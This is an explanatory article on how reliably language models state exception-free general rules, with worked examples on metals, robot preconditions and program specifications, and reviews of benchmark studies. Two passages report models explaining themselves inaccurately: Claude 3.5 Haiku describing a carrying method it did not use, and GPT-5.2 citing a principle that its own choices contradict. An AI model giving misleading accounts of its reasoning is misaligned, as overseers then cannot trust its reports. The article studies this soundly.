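# How reliable are the general rules that language models state?

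## What an exception-free rule claims, and how it can be wrong

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions in ordinary words. People often ask it about one particular thing, such as whether a mushroom is edible or what a clause in a lease means. They can also ask for a general rule that allows no exceptions, of the form "whenever A, then B". Such a rule is a far stronger claim than an answer about one case, because a single case of A without B is enough to refute it.

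When asked about iron, copper, lead and mercury in turn, a model could correctly answer that the first three are solid at room temperature and that mercury is liquid. If the user then asks for the general rule, the same model could state that all metals are solid at room temperature. A model that reasons at length before replying may check the rule against these cases, but it is not guaranteed to.

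*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) reports an extreme form of this gap. The experimenters gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, extra training until it could sort short strings of words by simple rules such as "contains the word 'lizard'". On ten such rules, it sorted more than 90% of new strings correctly, including strings altered to mislead it. In 200 attempts to state the rule, it never gave one that matched its own sorting. GPT-4, which worked from examples without the extra training, stated the rule correctly 72% of the time on the three kinds of rule it sorted best. Both models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the experiment does show that sorting cases and stating the rule are separate abilities.

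### The form of the rule

In logical notation the rule is

$$\forall x\,\bigl(A(x) \rightarrow B(x)\bigr)$$

or "for all x, if A(x) then B(x)". Here A(x) stands for "x is a metal" and B(x) for "x is solid at 20 °C", which pins down what room temperature means. A is the rule's precondition: what must hold for the conclusion B to follow. People use the same word for what must hold before an action is possible or before a program works as described. A counterexample is a case that meets the precondition but in which the conclusion is false. Mercury, which melts at about −39 °C, is one, and it refutes the rule however many solid metals stand on the other side.

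An exception is a case, or a class of cases, in which the conclusion fails even though the rest of the precondition holds. A rule that names its exception makes it part of the precondition. "All metals except mercury are solid" means that if x is a metal and x is not mercury, then x is solid. An exception that the rule does not name is a counterexample. Leaving out an exception is therefore the same logical mistake as leaving out a condition.

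In everyday English, "metals are solid at room temperature" doesn't mean that all metals are. It is a generic, a general sentence without a word like "all", and *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) calls tolerance of exceptions a hallmark of such sentences. A fair test therefore has to ask the model explicitly for a rule that holds in every case.

### Ways of failing

Five attempts at a rule about metals go wrong in five different ways.

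| Stated rule | Fault | What shows it |
|---|---|---|
| If x is a metal, x is solid at 20 °C. | Over-broad | Mercury is a metal and is liquid. |
| If x is a metal that melts above 1,000 °C, x is solid at 20 °C. | Over-narrow | Lead melts at 327 °C and is solid at 20 °C too. |
| If x is a metal that boils below −100 °C, x is solid at 20 °C. | Vacuous | No known metal boils below −100 °C. |
| If x is a metal, x is liquid at 20 °C. | Plainly false | Iron, copper, lead and nearly all the rest are solid. |
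| Metals are normally solid under ordinary conditions. | Too vague to check | Mercury could count as a counterexample or as "not normal". |

An over-broad rule has too weak a precondition, and adding an exception may not be enough to repair it. The rule "every metal except mercury is solid at room temperature" works for the stable pure elements. Caesium comes closest to breaking it, with a melting point of 28.5 °C, and would be liquid in a room at 29 °C. If alloys count as metals, the rule is still over-broad even at 20 °C, because galinstan, a commercial alloy of gallium, indium and tin, is liquid at that temperature.

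The over-narrow rule is true, but its precondition is too strong. It doesn't cover lead, so lead isn't a counterexample, and a search for counterexamples will never find the mistake. The fault appears only when someone wants to know which metals are solid, or reads "if" as "only if" and concludes that lead must be liquid. A rule can also be both too broad and too narrow. For example, "silvery metals are solid" wrongly includes mercury and leaves out gold and copper.

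A vacuous rule counts as true because, by a convention of logic, an if-then sentence is true wherever its condition is false. The rule about metals that boil below −100 °C has an absurd conclusion but no exceptions, because no such metals exist. An over-broad rule such as "metals are solid" is strictly speaking false, but unlike the plainly false "metals are liquid", it can be corrected with a short extra condition. The border between the two kinds is not sharp, and a rule that fails in half its cases could be classed as either.

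Vagueness is harder to deal with, because the obvious way to protect a rule from counterexamples is to hedge it. Philosophers of science know this problem from *ceteris paribus* laws, which hold "other things being equal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) lists generalizations, such as "the lack of vitamin C causes scurvy", that fail in some situations even though every stated condition holds. Read strictly, many of them are false, but with a hedge added, they seem to lose any clear meaning and become untestable. One example in the article, from a 1961 paper by Canfield and Lehrer, is a thread loaded with more weight than it can bear. The thread breaks, unless a magnet holds the weight up. One can add "and there is no magnet", but a complete law would have to exclude everything else that might save the thread, and Canfield and Lehrer argued that no list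 of exclusions could ever be complete. Some philosophers answer that "normally" can mean "with high probability", which makes the hedged law testable but allows exceptions.

Everyday statements also depend on more conditions than anyone could list in advance. *PaCo* (Qasemi, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) collected thousands of conditions that make such statements possible or impossible. For example, a glass is for drinking water if the water is not too hot, but not if the glass has shattered or the water is toxic. People leave these conditions unsaid because they are obvious, and they cope well enough with each one as it comes up. In open-ended matters, then, human experts could not state a rule with no exceptions either. Checking a rule for exceptions becomes fair once somebody has fixed the range of cases that count.

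Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CogRSI*, did this for rules about what the characters in a story know. Language models wrote the rules. The range of cases was a small formal world, a single room in which people come and go, fall asleep, whisper and peek into containers. Two other models each translated every rule into code, with one part to decide whether the rule applies and another to give its answer. A rule is *invalid* if both translations give the same wrong answer to some question. It is *valid* if there is no such question and the translations agree at least four times in five. Rules that hardly ever apply are *vacuous*, and the rest are *ambiguous*. "A character who is in the room knows what happens" is invalid, because the character may be asleep. The scheme does not separate over-broad rules from plainly false ones. It also has no label for over-narrow rules, so a rule that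 covers only the easy stories counts as valid if it applies often enough.

### Why people ask for rules

A rule written in words, logic or code can stay in use after the model that wrote it is gone. In *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that explicit rules are valuable because people can inspect them, correct them without retraining a model, test them on new data and pass them on. Planners, programs that string actions together to reach a goal, need to know the conditions under which each action works. Program specifications state what a piece of software requires and what it guarantees in return. Expert systems apply stored rules to patients or loan applications, and a person who receives a rule as the explanation of a decision can try it on other cases. If a rule omits a condition, the harm comes later, when nobody may be checking for it. A warehouse planner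 with the rule that all metals are solid will put mercury on an open pallet, and a specification that omits a requirement can lead other programmers to call the software in ways that crash it. Gao and colleagues observe that people often leave conditions out of the record, and that knowledge without its conditions is unsafe to reuse.

A rule's usefulness in practice is weak evidence that it is true. In one experiment by Zheng and colleagues, sets of model-written rules helped another model answer questions about pairs of stories that differ in what a character sees. With the rules, the model got both stories right in 96.6% of pairs, compared with 94.5% with a principle written by experts and 94.0% with neither. But of the nine rules in those sets that the audit could classify as valid or invalid, seven were invalid. The model seems to have treated the rules as hints and overruled them when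 they conflicted with the story. Across 1,139 stories chosen because a rule gave the wrong answer, adding the rule changed a correct answer to a wrong one in only 8.6%. A planner can't overrule a rule in this way, because it applies the rule as written.

### Where the rule comes from

A language model can recall a rule from training, infer it from examples in the prompt (the text that the user supplies), or extract it from a document. The rule that all metals are solid at room temperature can go wrong in each case for a different reason. If the model recalls the rule, its training text probably contained the unqualified sentence many times, because writers seldom mention the exception, mercury. If it infers the rule from iron, copper, tin and lead, every example fits. If it extracts the rule from a handbook, it may miss an exception given in a footnote. Accurate extraction is therefore not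 evidence that a model generalizes well from examples, and neither ability shows that the rules it recalls include their conditions.

*AuDiR* (2026), a test of reasoning about sounds, asked Google's Gemini-3.8-flash to recall the rules behind families of questions, and a separate run of the same model graded the replies. In five families the model stated the rule incompletely, and it answered 20.7% of their 58 questions correctly. In three others it stated a different rule, yet it answered 55.6% of their 36 questions correctly. Eight families are far too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't support judging a model's skill by the rules it states.

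Researchers have studied more closely how models infer rules from examples. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave models puzzles in which a few coloured grids change according to a hidden rule. The model had to write the rule and apply it to a new grid. When OpenAI's o3 received the grids as text and got the new grid right, its rule was wrong or relied on an unintended pattern about 27% of the time. For people the share was about 7%, though about a fifth of their rules were too unclear to classify. In one puzzle the answer was the colour in the middle, but Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a rule about sorting the least frequent colour codes and taking the second smallest. That rule happened to give the right grid, and it fitted every example, so checking it against the examples could not reveal the mistake.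 When o3 received the grids as images instead, it stated the intended rule more often (40.0% of puzzles) than it produced the right grid (29.2%).

Models can also produce over-broad rules when they don't have to discover the rules, only pick out the existing ones that apply. In *RuleTrek* (2026), a benchmark of complex scenarios, models working on cybersecurity often identified the general requirements but overlooked controls that apply only under a specific condition. In a game, they merged the movement rules for different travel paces, although each has its own conditions.

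### Truth, agreement and mechanism

We can ask whether a stated rule is true of the world, whether it agrees with the model's own answers about specific cases, and whether it describes how the model reaches those answers. Anyone relying on the rule needs it to be true, so the answers to the other two questions matter here as evidence of whether it is.

If a model states that all metals are solid at 20 °C but also answers that mercury is liquid at 20 °C, the user can tell without consulting a chemist that at least one of the statements is false. In other cases, the rule may be right and the answer about the example wrong. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. Even when the definition was right, the models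 misjudged whether an example fitted the concept about 28% of the time (guessing would give 50%), and they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are dated. Agreement between a rule and an answer proves less than a contradiction does, because a model that stated the same rule about metals and answered that mercury is solid would be consistent but wrong both times.

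More recent models give reasons that carry information about their answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models explain individual decisions, then checked whether each explanation helped other models predict what the same model would decide in a similar case. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the wrong predictions, but 5–15% of them misled all five predicting models. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. The swapped case is a counterexample to the principle as a description of GPT-5.2's choices, whether or not the principle is good ethics.

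A rule that a model states can be true and agree with the model's answers without describing how the model reached them. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers followed the computation inside the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That method is correct for every pair of whole numbers and also gives 95, but the model hadn't used it. Correct answers therefore lend little support to a rule if the model reached them another way.

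## How a stated rule is checked

Correct answers don't show that a stated rule is correct, so someone has to test the rule itself. Suppose a robot can unlock a door whenever it is at the door, the door is locked and it is holding the key. A tester who knows this asks a model for the conditions, and the model states that the robot must be at the door, the door must be locked and the light must be on. The tester turns this answer into a condition that a computer can evaluate, compares it with what the robot can do in a chosen set of situations, and classifies any errors. This rule is over-broad because it omits the key, so the condition holds when the robot is at the locked door with the light on but can't unlock it without the key. The rule is also over-narrow because it requires light, although a robot with the key can unlock the door in the dark.

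### Eliciting the rule

A model may state different rules when asked the same question again. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had models play a guessing game about a hidden rule for three numbers, such as "all even". In each round, the model stated its current guess, proposed three new numbers and learned whether they fitted the hidden rule. For each of 100 guesses by Qwen3-8B, a small model, they had it guess ten more times from the same point in the game. On average, 81.6% of the new guesses agreed with the original one. So a tester who asks once and finds a condition missing can't tell whether the model would usually include it.

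The way a model is asked affects its results even when it only has to extract a rule from a supplied text. Norouzifar, Kourani and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models*, wrote 31 rules about loans, farm subsidies and insurance claims, each in three wordings. Models found about 8 percentage points more of the rules when given one sentence at a time than when given a whole paragraph. Without examples, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 found 90% of the rules when given single sentences and 59% when given paragraphs. The share hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro (98% and 95%).

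### Comparing lists of conditions

If the ground truth is a list of conditions, the cheapest comparison is to count matches. Planning research often does this, because its standard notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), lists the preconditions and effects of every action. Let T be the set of true conditions and S the set of stated ones. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|T|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

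Precision is the share of the stated conditions that are among the true ones, and recall is the share of the true conditions that the model stated. F1 is high only if both are high. In the robot example, S and T each contain three conditions and have two in common ("at the door" and "door locked"), so precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3. Other answers to the same question would score as follows.

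| Stated conditions | Precision | Recall | F1 | What the robot does wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the door, door locked, light on | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 | Tries without the key, and won't try in the dark |
| At the door, door locked | 1 | 2/3 | 0.80 | Tries without the key |
| At the door, door locked, holding the key, light on | 3/4 | 1 | 0.86 | Won't try in the dark |

Low recall suggests that a rule is too broad, and low precision suggests that it is too narrow. F1 alone doesn't show which problem a rule has, which is a good reason to report all three.

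The count also goes wrong when one rule has several correct wordings. If the model lists the three true conditions and adds "the door is closed", precision drops to 3/4. But the extra condition changes nothing, because a locked door is already closed, at least in a simple model of doors. The same problem occurs when researchers count whole rules, as Norouzifar and colleagues do. Suppose the reference rule is that a payment order must follow when someone unblocks a claim. A model that also lists "if someone unblocks a claim, there is a payment order" loses precision, even though this second rule follows from the first.

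Comparing the text of the rules is a worse check. In *Text2World*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models write PDDL from descriptions that deliberately left out the preconditions, so the models had to supply them from background knowledge. They reported F1 for preconditions and a similarity score, as does *Agent2World* (2025). The similarity score is 1 minus the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. By this formula, "door locked" and "door not locked" are 73% similar, although they have opposite meanings. In *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025), the similarity score compares preconditions and effects instead of characters, and a separate test checks whether the whole planning model with the new action is equivalent to the original.

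Behaviour is worth testing separately, because the two kinds of score can differ widely. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, asked language models to propose repairs to 12 planning models damaged by random additions and deletions of preconditions and effects. GLM 5.2 had the highest F1 of the language models, 0.87 against the true repairs. They then tested the repairs on plans that should work and plans that should fail. GLM 5.2's repairs passed 82% of these tests on average, but only 6% in one planning model. An older program that uses no language model had an F1 of only 0.49 but passed every test.

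The older program keeps editing until the given tests pass, so its perfect score is less impressive than it looks. It picks a smallest set of edits that works, which is often not the original set. GLM 5.2 was given only the damaged planning model and inferred the intended conditions from the names of the actions. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was also given the tests, it passed 92% of them, with an F1 of 0.82. A single wrong precondition on a common action can block many plans, but F1 counts it the same as any other mistake.

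### Comparing meanings

What matters to someone using the rule is which cases it covers. Let P be the true condition and P′ the stated one. P′ is *too weak* if it admits a case that P excludes, and *too strong* if it excludes a case that P admits. It is correct if neither happens, which takes two implications:

$$\text{not too weak:}\quad \forall x\,\bigl(P'(x) \rightarrow P(x)\bigr)$$

$$\text{not too strong:}\quad \forall x\,\bigl(P(x) \rightarrow P'(x)\bigr)$$

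*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for programs with formal specifications, shows how a condition can be too weak or too strong, using a program that removes the item at position k from a list. Positions start at 0, so in a list of five items k must be less than 5. The condition "k is less than 6" is too weak because it allows position 5, which has no item, while "k is less than 4" is too strong because it excludes position 4, the last item.

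Many papers call these two properties soundness and completeness, but they disagree on which is which. Ye and colleagues call a precondition sound if it isn't too strong and complete if it isn't too weak. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark of the same kind, uses the words the other way round.

Both usages make sense. Ye and colleagues refer to the set of programs that meet a specification. When a precondition admits more inputs, a program must handle more of them, so fewer programs meet the specification. Xie and colleagues refer to the inputs themselves. The terms "too weak" and "too strong" avoid the confusion.

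The same two tests work for a guarantee about a program's output, but here a guarantee that is too weak lets wrong results through.

Precision and recall can also measure behaviour. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) compares the states that a learned action leads to with those that the real action leads to. A precision of 1 means that the learned action model never predicts a result that can't happen, and a recall of 1 means that it predicts every result that can. Rewording a condition doesn't lower either score as long as the action still does the same thing.

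### Choosing the cases

Testers rarely check every case. The usual choice is a random sample, which is good at finding common exceptions and bad at finding rare ones. Suppose a rule fails in 0.2% of the cases it covers, or one in 500. The chance that a single random test passes is 0.998, so the chance that 300 independent tests all pass is

$$0.998^{300} \approx 0.55$$

The tester is more likely to clear this false rule than to refute it.

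The calculation can be turned around to ask how common exceptions could still be after n tests without a failure. The highest exception rate p that would produce such a clean run at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged it on surgeons who reported series of keyhole operations without a single disastrous injury to a blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100. For a stated rule, 300 clean tests show with 95% confidence only that exceptions make up less than about 1% of cases. To exclude a rate of 0.2% takes about 1,500.

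More confidence requires more tests, but not many more. Borchmann, Hanika and Obiedkov (2018), in *Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries*, derive a general formula for an algorithm that learns if-then rules by questioning an expert. If errors make up at least a share ε of cases, (1/ε) · ln(1/δ) random cases are enough to keep the risk of missing them all below δ. For ε = 0.2%, lowering the risk from 5% to 1% raises the number of tests to about 2,300. No finite number of tests brings the bound on this risk to zero, so random sampling alone can't establish that a rule has no exceptions unless it happens to cover every case.

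These numbers count only cases that the rule covers. If its precondition holds in one case out of a hundred, a tester must draw about 150,000 random cases to get 1,500 relevant ones. To avoid this problem, *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* draws an equal share of its 500 test states for each action, where possible from states in which that action can be carried out. The rate also depends on where the cases come from. Mercury is one metal among dozens in the periodic table, but a workshop that repairs old barometers deals with it every day.

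Even a useless rule can score well if the test cases are chosen carelessly. Borchmann and colleagues consider scoring a set of rules by how often it correctly classifies combinations of attributes as possible or impossible. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 1,048,576 combinations. If only 1,000 of them are possible, the hypothesis that nothing is possible is wrong about less than 0.1% of them. They propose a stricter measure that compares everything one can infer from each combination using the scored rules with everything one can infer using the true ones.

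Random sampling has three main alternatives.

| Method | What it means if no exception turns up | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Exceptions are probably rarer than 3/n | Misses rare exceptions |
| Exhaustive enumeration | There are none in the chosen range | The number of cases doubles with each yes-or-no fact |
| Solver or checked proof | There are none, even among infinitely many cases | Needs both conditions in formal logic, and may give no answer |
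| Targeted search | This search found none | Gives no bound on the exception rate |

The simplest way to check a rule, where feasible, is to test it on every possible case. A computer can go through the roughly one million combinations of 20 true-or-false facts in moments, but 40 facts give about a trillion.

A solver is a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. To find out whether P′ is too weak, the tester uses a solver to look for a case in which P′ is true and P is false. The solver either finds such a case, proves that none exists, or stops without an answer. A language model can also write the proof, and its mistakes do no harm because a separate program checks every step. Xie and colleagues test preconditions this way, allowing up to five attempts to repair a failed proof before people take over.

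Ye and colleagues' evaluator first tries to prove each implication, then runs prepared test cases, and finally generates further values automatically if some remain open. It returns "holds" only with a proof and "does not hold" only with a counterexample. If the tests pass but there is no proof, it returns "might hold", and if the tools can't handle the implication, it returns "unknown". Ye and colleagues regard "might hold" as strong evidence because their tests run every line of the reference program. But the median problem has only 5 valid and 12 invalid test cases, and tests that run every line can still miss unusual inputs.

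Targeted search makes better use of a small number of tests. Xie and colleagues had a language model write subtly broken versions of a correct program, kept those that passed some tests and failed others, and collected their wrong outputs. They produced more wrong outputs by making small mechanical changes to the code or to the correct answers. A complete specification should reject all of these outputs. One reference specification, for a program that returns the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, accepted the positions −9 and −8.

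To show that a rule's condition is too weak, one needs a case that meets the condition but where the conclusion fails. To show that it is too strong, one needs a case where the conclusion holds even though the condition isn't met. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and let them test other triples. The rule was "any three increasing numbers", and only 6 people got it right the first time they stated a rule. Someone who suspects "each number is two more than the last" and tries only triples like 8, 10, 12 will always be told that they fit. They can learn that their rule is too strong only by trying a triple that breaks it but fits the hidden rule, such as 1, 2, 3.

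Jhaveri and colleagues gave language models a version of Wason's game, and the models made the same mistake of mostly proposing triples that fitted their current guess. Models that reason before answering found 42% of the hidden rules on average, and 56% when told to consider opposites or to look for two complementary rules at once. Models that don't reason first did slightly worse when told to look for two rules. The models date from 2024 and 2025, but the logic applies to any person or machine that tests a rule.

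### Translating and judging

Most stated rules are in ordinary English, which a computer can't run, so they have to be translated into code, usually by another language model. In a sample dialogue by Jhaveri and colleagues, a model states the rule "All three numbers are not even". This can mean that none of the three is even or that at least one isn't, and the triple 2, 4, 5 satisfies only the second reading. If the translation uses the wrong reading, the check may refute a different rule from the one the model stated.

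Jhaveri and colleagues had a model translate each guess into a short Python function and sent the function back for correction if it crashed. Because a function can run without crashing and still misstate the guess, they also compared 200 of the resulting verdicts on triples with a person's, and 197 agreed. Zheng and colleagues used two independent translations of their rules about stories as a safeguard, though both translators can misread a sentence in the same way.

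Some rules can't be translated into runnable code. Xie and colleagues built a tool that translated about 85% of guarantees, and they had people review the rest. Among problems from the programming site LeetCode, the tool's failure rate rose from 5.3% for easy problems to 18.0% for hard ones. A study that dropped the rules it couldn't translate would be left with the easier ones, so its error rate would probably be too low.

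Syntax errors need to be separated from errors in the rule itself, because a misplaced bracket doesn't show whether a language model knows when a robot can unlock a door. Hu and colleagues therefore compute F1 for preconditions only if the model's PDDL has no syntax errors. Of the planning models GPT-4o-mini wrote, 48.5% met this condition at first and 72.3% did after three rounds of correction.

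The other way to compare two rules in words is to ask a language model whether they mean the same thing. How well this works seems to depend heavily on the task. In the number game, the judge agreed with a person on 198 of 200 guesses. The rules were short, and the judge had notes on which wordings to accept and which near misses to reject. In early 2025, Hu and colleagues asked people and a language model to find errors in actions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written in PDDL. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was only 0.10. Current models would very likely do better, but the result suggests that a judge that is reliable on simple rules may not be reliable on complicated ones.

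Even the 99% agreement deserves some caution. Several of the wrong guesses that Jhaveri and colleagues print as examples are far from the true rule, such as a geometric progression where the rule was "all cube numbers". The difficult cases for a judge are guesses that differ from the rule by one condition, and those matter most here. Small error rates also add up, because a model in the game can make up to 45 guesses and succeeds if the judge accepts any of them. If a judge accepted 1% of wrong guesses at random, a model that made 45 wrong guesses would still have a 36% chance of being credited with finding the rule.

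### When the ground truth is wrong

All of this assumes that P, the true condition, is known. In practice, a person or a model has to write P down, and both sometimes leave out conditions. For *VeriContest*, experts wrote 91 of the 1,006 problems by hand and reviewed the others, which an AI coding agent had drafted. Of the specifications, 132 (13.1%) needed correction. The experts' first review found 45 of these, tests with deliberately wrong outputs found another 60, and closer review of preconditions and of the guarantees that the tool couldn't translate found the other 27.

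One of the faulty specifications was for a program that works out how many burgers of two sizes use up a given supply of tomato and cheese slices. The specification required that if the program returned an answer, the supplies allowed one. But it did not require an answer whenever the supplies allowed one, so a program could return nothing and still comply. The two reviewers disagreed about this specification at first. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixed it. If a model had written the correct version, a comparison with the faulty reference would have marked it as too strong.

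Ground truth can also be vague. For example, Norouzifar and colleagues use the sentence "One claim can be either accepted or rejected." Their reference rule is that no claim is both, but the sentence could also mean that every claim must end up as one or the other. A model that extracts the second rule has missed the intended meaning, but its reading is consistent with the wording.

Checking a rule against records of what happened is no safer. A small example log by Norouzifar and colleagues contains five insurance claims, three of them cancelled. For two of the cancelled claims, the log shows that the claim was created first, but for the third it shows only the cancellation. The third could be a counterexample to the rule that a claim must be created before it can be cancelled, but more likely someone forgot to record its creation.

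## Experiments in which the rule is known because the experimenter planted it

Experimenters can remove doubt about the correct rule by inventing it themselves. A program applies the rule to hundreds or thousands of cases, and the model receives the cases but not the rule. The experimenters can then check the rule the model states against the one they invented. They can include the cases in extra training, so that the model must later state the rule from memory, or in the prompt, so that it must infer the rule when it answers.

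### Rules behind facts learned in training

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), the experimenters gave meaningless six-letter names to 19 simple functions on whole numbers, such as adding 14 or dividing by 3 and rounding down. They then trained GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to predict what each function returns for a given number. None of the training examples defined a function. When they later asked for definitions, GPT-3.5 could give correct ones for most of the simple functions, but it struggled with more complex ones that multiply the input by one number and add another.

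A single example can't reveal the function, since one that turns 19 into 6 might divide by 3 and round down, or it might subtract 13. GPT-3.5 must therefore have combined evidence from many training examples. It had probably seen the simplest functions many times before, but it also did well on unusual ones such as x + 883.

The invented names showed which examples belonged together, but ordinary text rarely provides such labels. In a harder version, the experimenters left the names out. Each example contained three inputs with their outputs from one of two functions, such as x − 1 or 3x. The model learned to produce suitable outputs almost perfectly. When it had to pick the two functions from a list of five, it did poorly, though better than guessing.

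Sherburn and colleagues trained GPT-3 to sort strings of words by different kinds of rule. Each prompt included 32 labelled strings that showed the rule's details, such as which word had to be present. The model sorted strings well but never stated the rule. The researchers then trained it on correct explanations for nine kinds of rule, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this for each kind. It still never stated the rule correctly for seven of the ten kinds, and it was correct more than 15% of the time for only one. It was better at choosing between a correct and an incorrect description, and after similar training it beat chance on nine kinds. But it could have done this without knowing the rule, by picking the description that looked more like the strings.

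These experiments had different results, perhaps because this version of GPT-3 lacked GPT-3.5's training in following instructions. Both models are old, but *Connecting the Dots* at least shows that a model can learn a rule from cases alone and then state it.

### Good predictions, wrong rules

The most detailed evidence on rules inferred from a prompt comes from *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, October 2026). It uses 48 invented rules that decide whether an item "helps" or "hurts". Each item has seven or eight attributes (x1, x2 and so on), each of which is low, medium or high, and each rule depends on at most four of them. In an AND rule, an item helps only if it meets every condition, and in an OR rule, it helps if it meets at least one. An "m-of-K" rule requires a minimum number of conditions, such as two out of three. The prompt told the model which of these forms the rule had.

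Each prompt also contained 100 or 200 labelled examples, half of them helpful and half harmful. If several rules fit the examples, a model could state a wrong one without contradicting them, so Liu and colleagues listed every possible rule of the given form and eliminated those that conflicted with the examples. The true rule was the only one left in all 48 cases with 200 examples, and in 47 with 100.

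Liu and colleagues tested four models whose weights anyone can download: Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-2-27B and Mistral-Small-24B. In one condition, the model answered whether a new item helps or hurts. In another, it stated the rule, and they applied that rule to the same new items. Guessing would score 50% in both conditions. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Form of rule | Direct answers correct | Stated rule gives the correct answer | Attributes listed, on average |
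|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 72–83% | 52–63% | 7.2–7.5 |
| OR | 69–80% | 50–51% | 6.9–7.5 |
| m-of-K | 67–73% | 51–53% | 6.6–7.5 |

The rules that the models stated were little more accurate than coin flips, although the same models had predicted fairly well from the same examples. Of the questions that a model answered correctly when asked directly, its own rule gave the wrong answer to between 32% and 39%. Cases where the rule was right and the direct answer wrong were much less common. For Qwen2.5-72B, only the direct answer was right on 84 questions, and only the rule was right on 18.

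All of the models listed nearly every attribute, so none ever listed exactly the ones that mattered. An AND rule that includes an irrelevant attribute can still be correct in effect if it allows that attribute to be low, medium or high, because the condition then excludes nothing. About 6% of Qwen2.5-72B's AND rules were correct in this sense. It stated no correct OR or m-of-K rules, and the other models stated no correct rules of any form.

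Difficulty in applying rules can't explain the gap. When Liu and colleagues gave the models the correct rule in plain English, they classified 76% to 100% of new items correctly, depending on the model and the form.

The gap also appeared outside the invented world, on a well-known dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms. Qwen2.5-72B classified 96% of new mushrooms correctly when asked directly, but its stated rule classified only 67% correctly. The models' rules for this dataset used between 4.4 and 13.4 attributes on average, while a documented reference rule uses four.

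### Why an extra attribute narrows one rule and widens another

Liu and colleagues describe the models' rules as over-specified, meaning that they contain too much. For someone who wants to know which cases a rule covers, the word hides an important difference. Suppose that an item helps if x1 is medium or high *and* x5 is low or medium. If a model adds a third condition about x2, an item has to pass one more test, so fewer items qualify and the rule becomes over-narrow. If the true rule joins the same conditions with *or*, the third condition gives items one more way to qualify, and the rule becomes over-broad. With P₁ and P₂ for the true conditions and Q for the extra one,

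$$(P_1 \wedge P_2 \wedge Q) \rightarrow (P_1 \wedge P_2), \qquad (P_1 \vee P_2) \rightarrow (P_1 \vee P_2 \vee Q)$$

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or".

The effect grows quickly. Seven attributes with three levels each allow 3⁷ = 2,187 different items. If every condition allows two of the three levels, the number of items that help is as follows:

| Number of conditions | Joined by AND | Joined by OR |
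|---|---|---|
| 2 | 972 | 1,944 |
| 3 | 648 | 2,106 |
| 7 | 128 | 2,186 |

An OR rule with a condition on every attribute therefore classifies nearly everything as helpful. Half of the test items were harmful, so such a rule would classify about half of the items correctly, which is how the models' OR rules scored.

Models also allowed extra levels of an attribute, which broadens a rule of any form. This mistake was common in the OR rules. When a model listed a relevant attribute with the wrong levels, it had allowed too many in 63% to 96% of cases. In an m-of-K rule, extra attributes and extra levels both broaden the rule, but a higher m narrows it. Three of the four models always set m too high when they got it wrong, so their mistakes partly offset each other.

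The OR rules may have been harder because they call for a less obvious method. Under an AND rule, every helpful item meets every condition, so a model can find the rule by allowing, for each attribute, the levels that occur among the helpful items. With at least 50 helpful items, an irrelevant attribute will almost certainly show all three levels and so exclude nothing. This method fails under an OR rule, because a helpful item needs to meet only one condition. All three levels of every attribute will usually occur among the helpful items, and the resulting rule classes everything as helpful. A model can instead find the rule from the harmful items, which fail every condition, by allowing only the levels that never occur among them.

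The models' errors suggest that they used the AND method for both forms, though the experiment didn't test this directly. When Liu and colleagues told the models which attributes mattered, the models stated between 19% and 84% of the AND rules correctly, but still none of the OR or m-of-K rules.

### Hints, reasoning and training

Supplying both the relevant attributes and their levels raised success to 97–100% for AND rules and 81–100% for OR rules. But for these two forms the attributes and levels are the whole rule, so the model only had to copy it.

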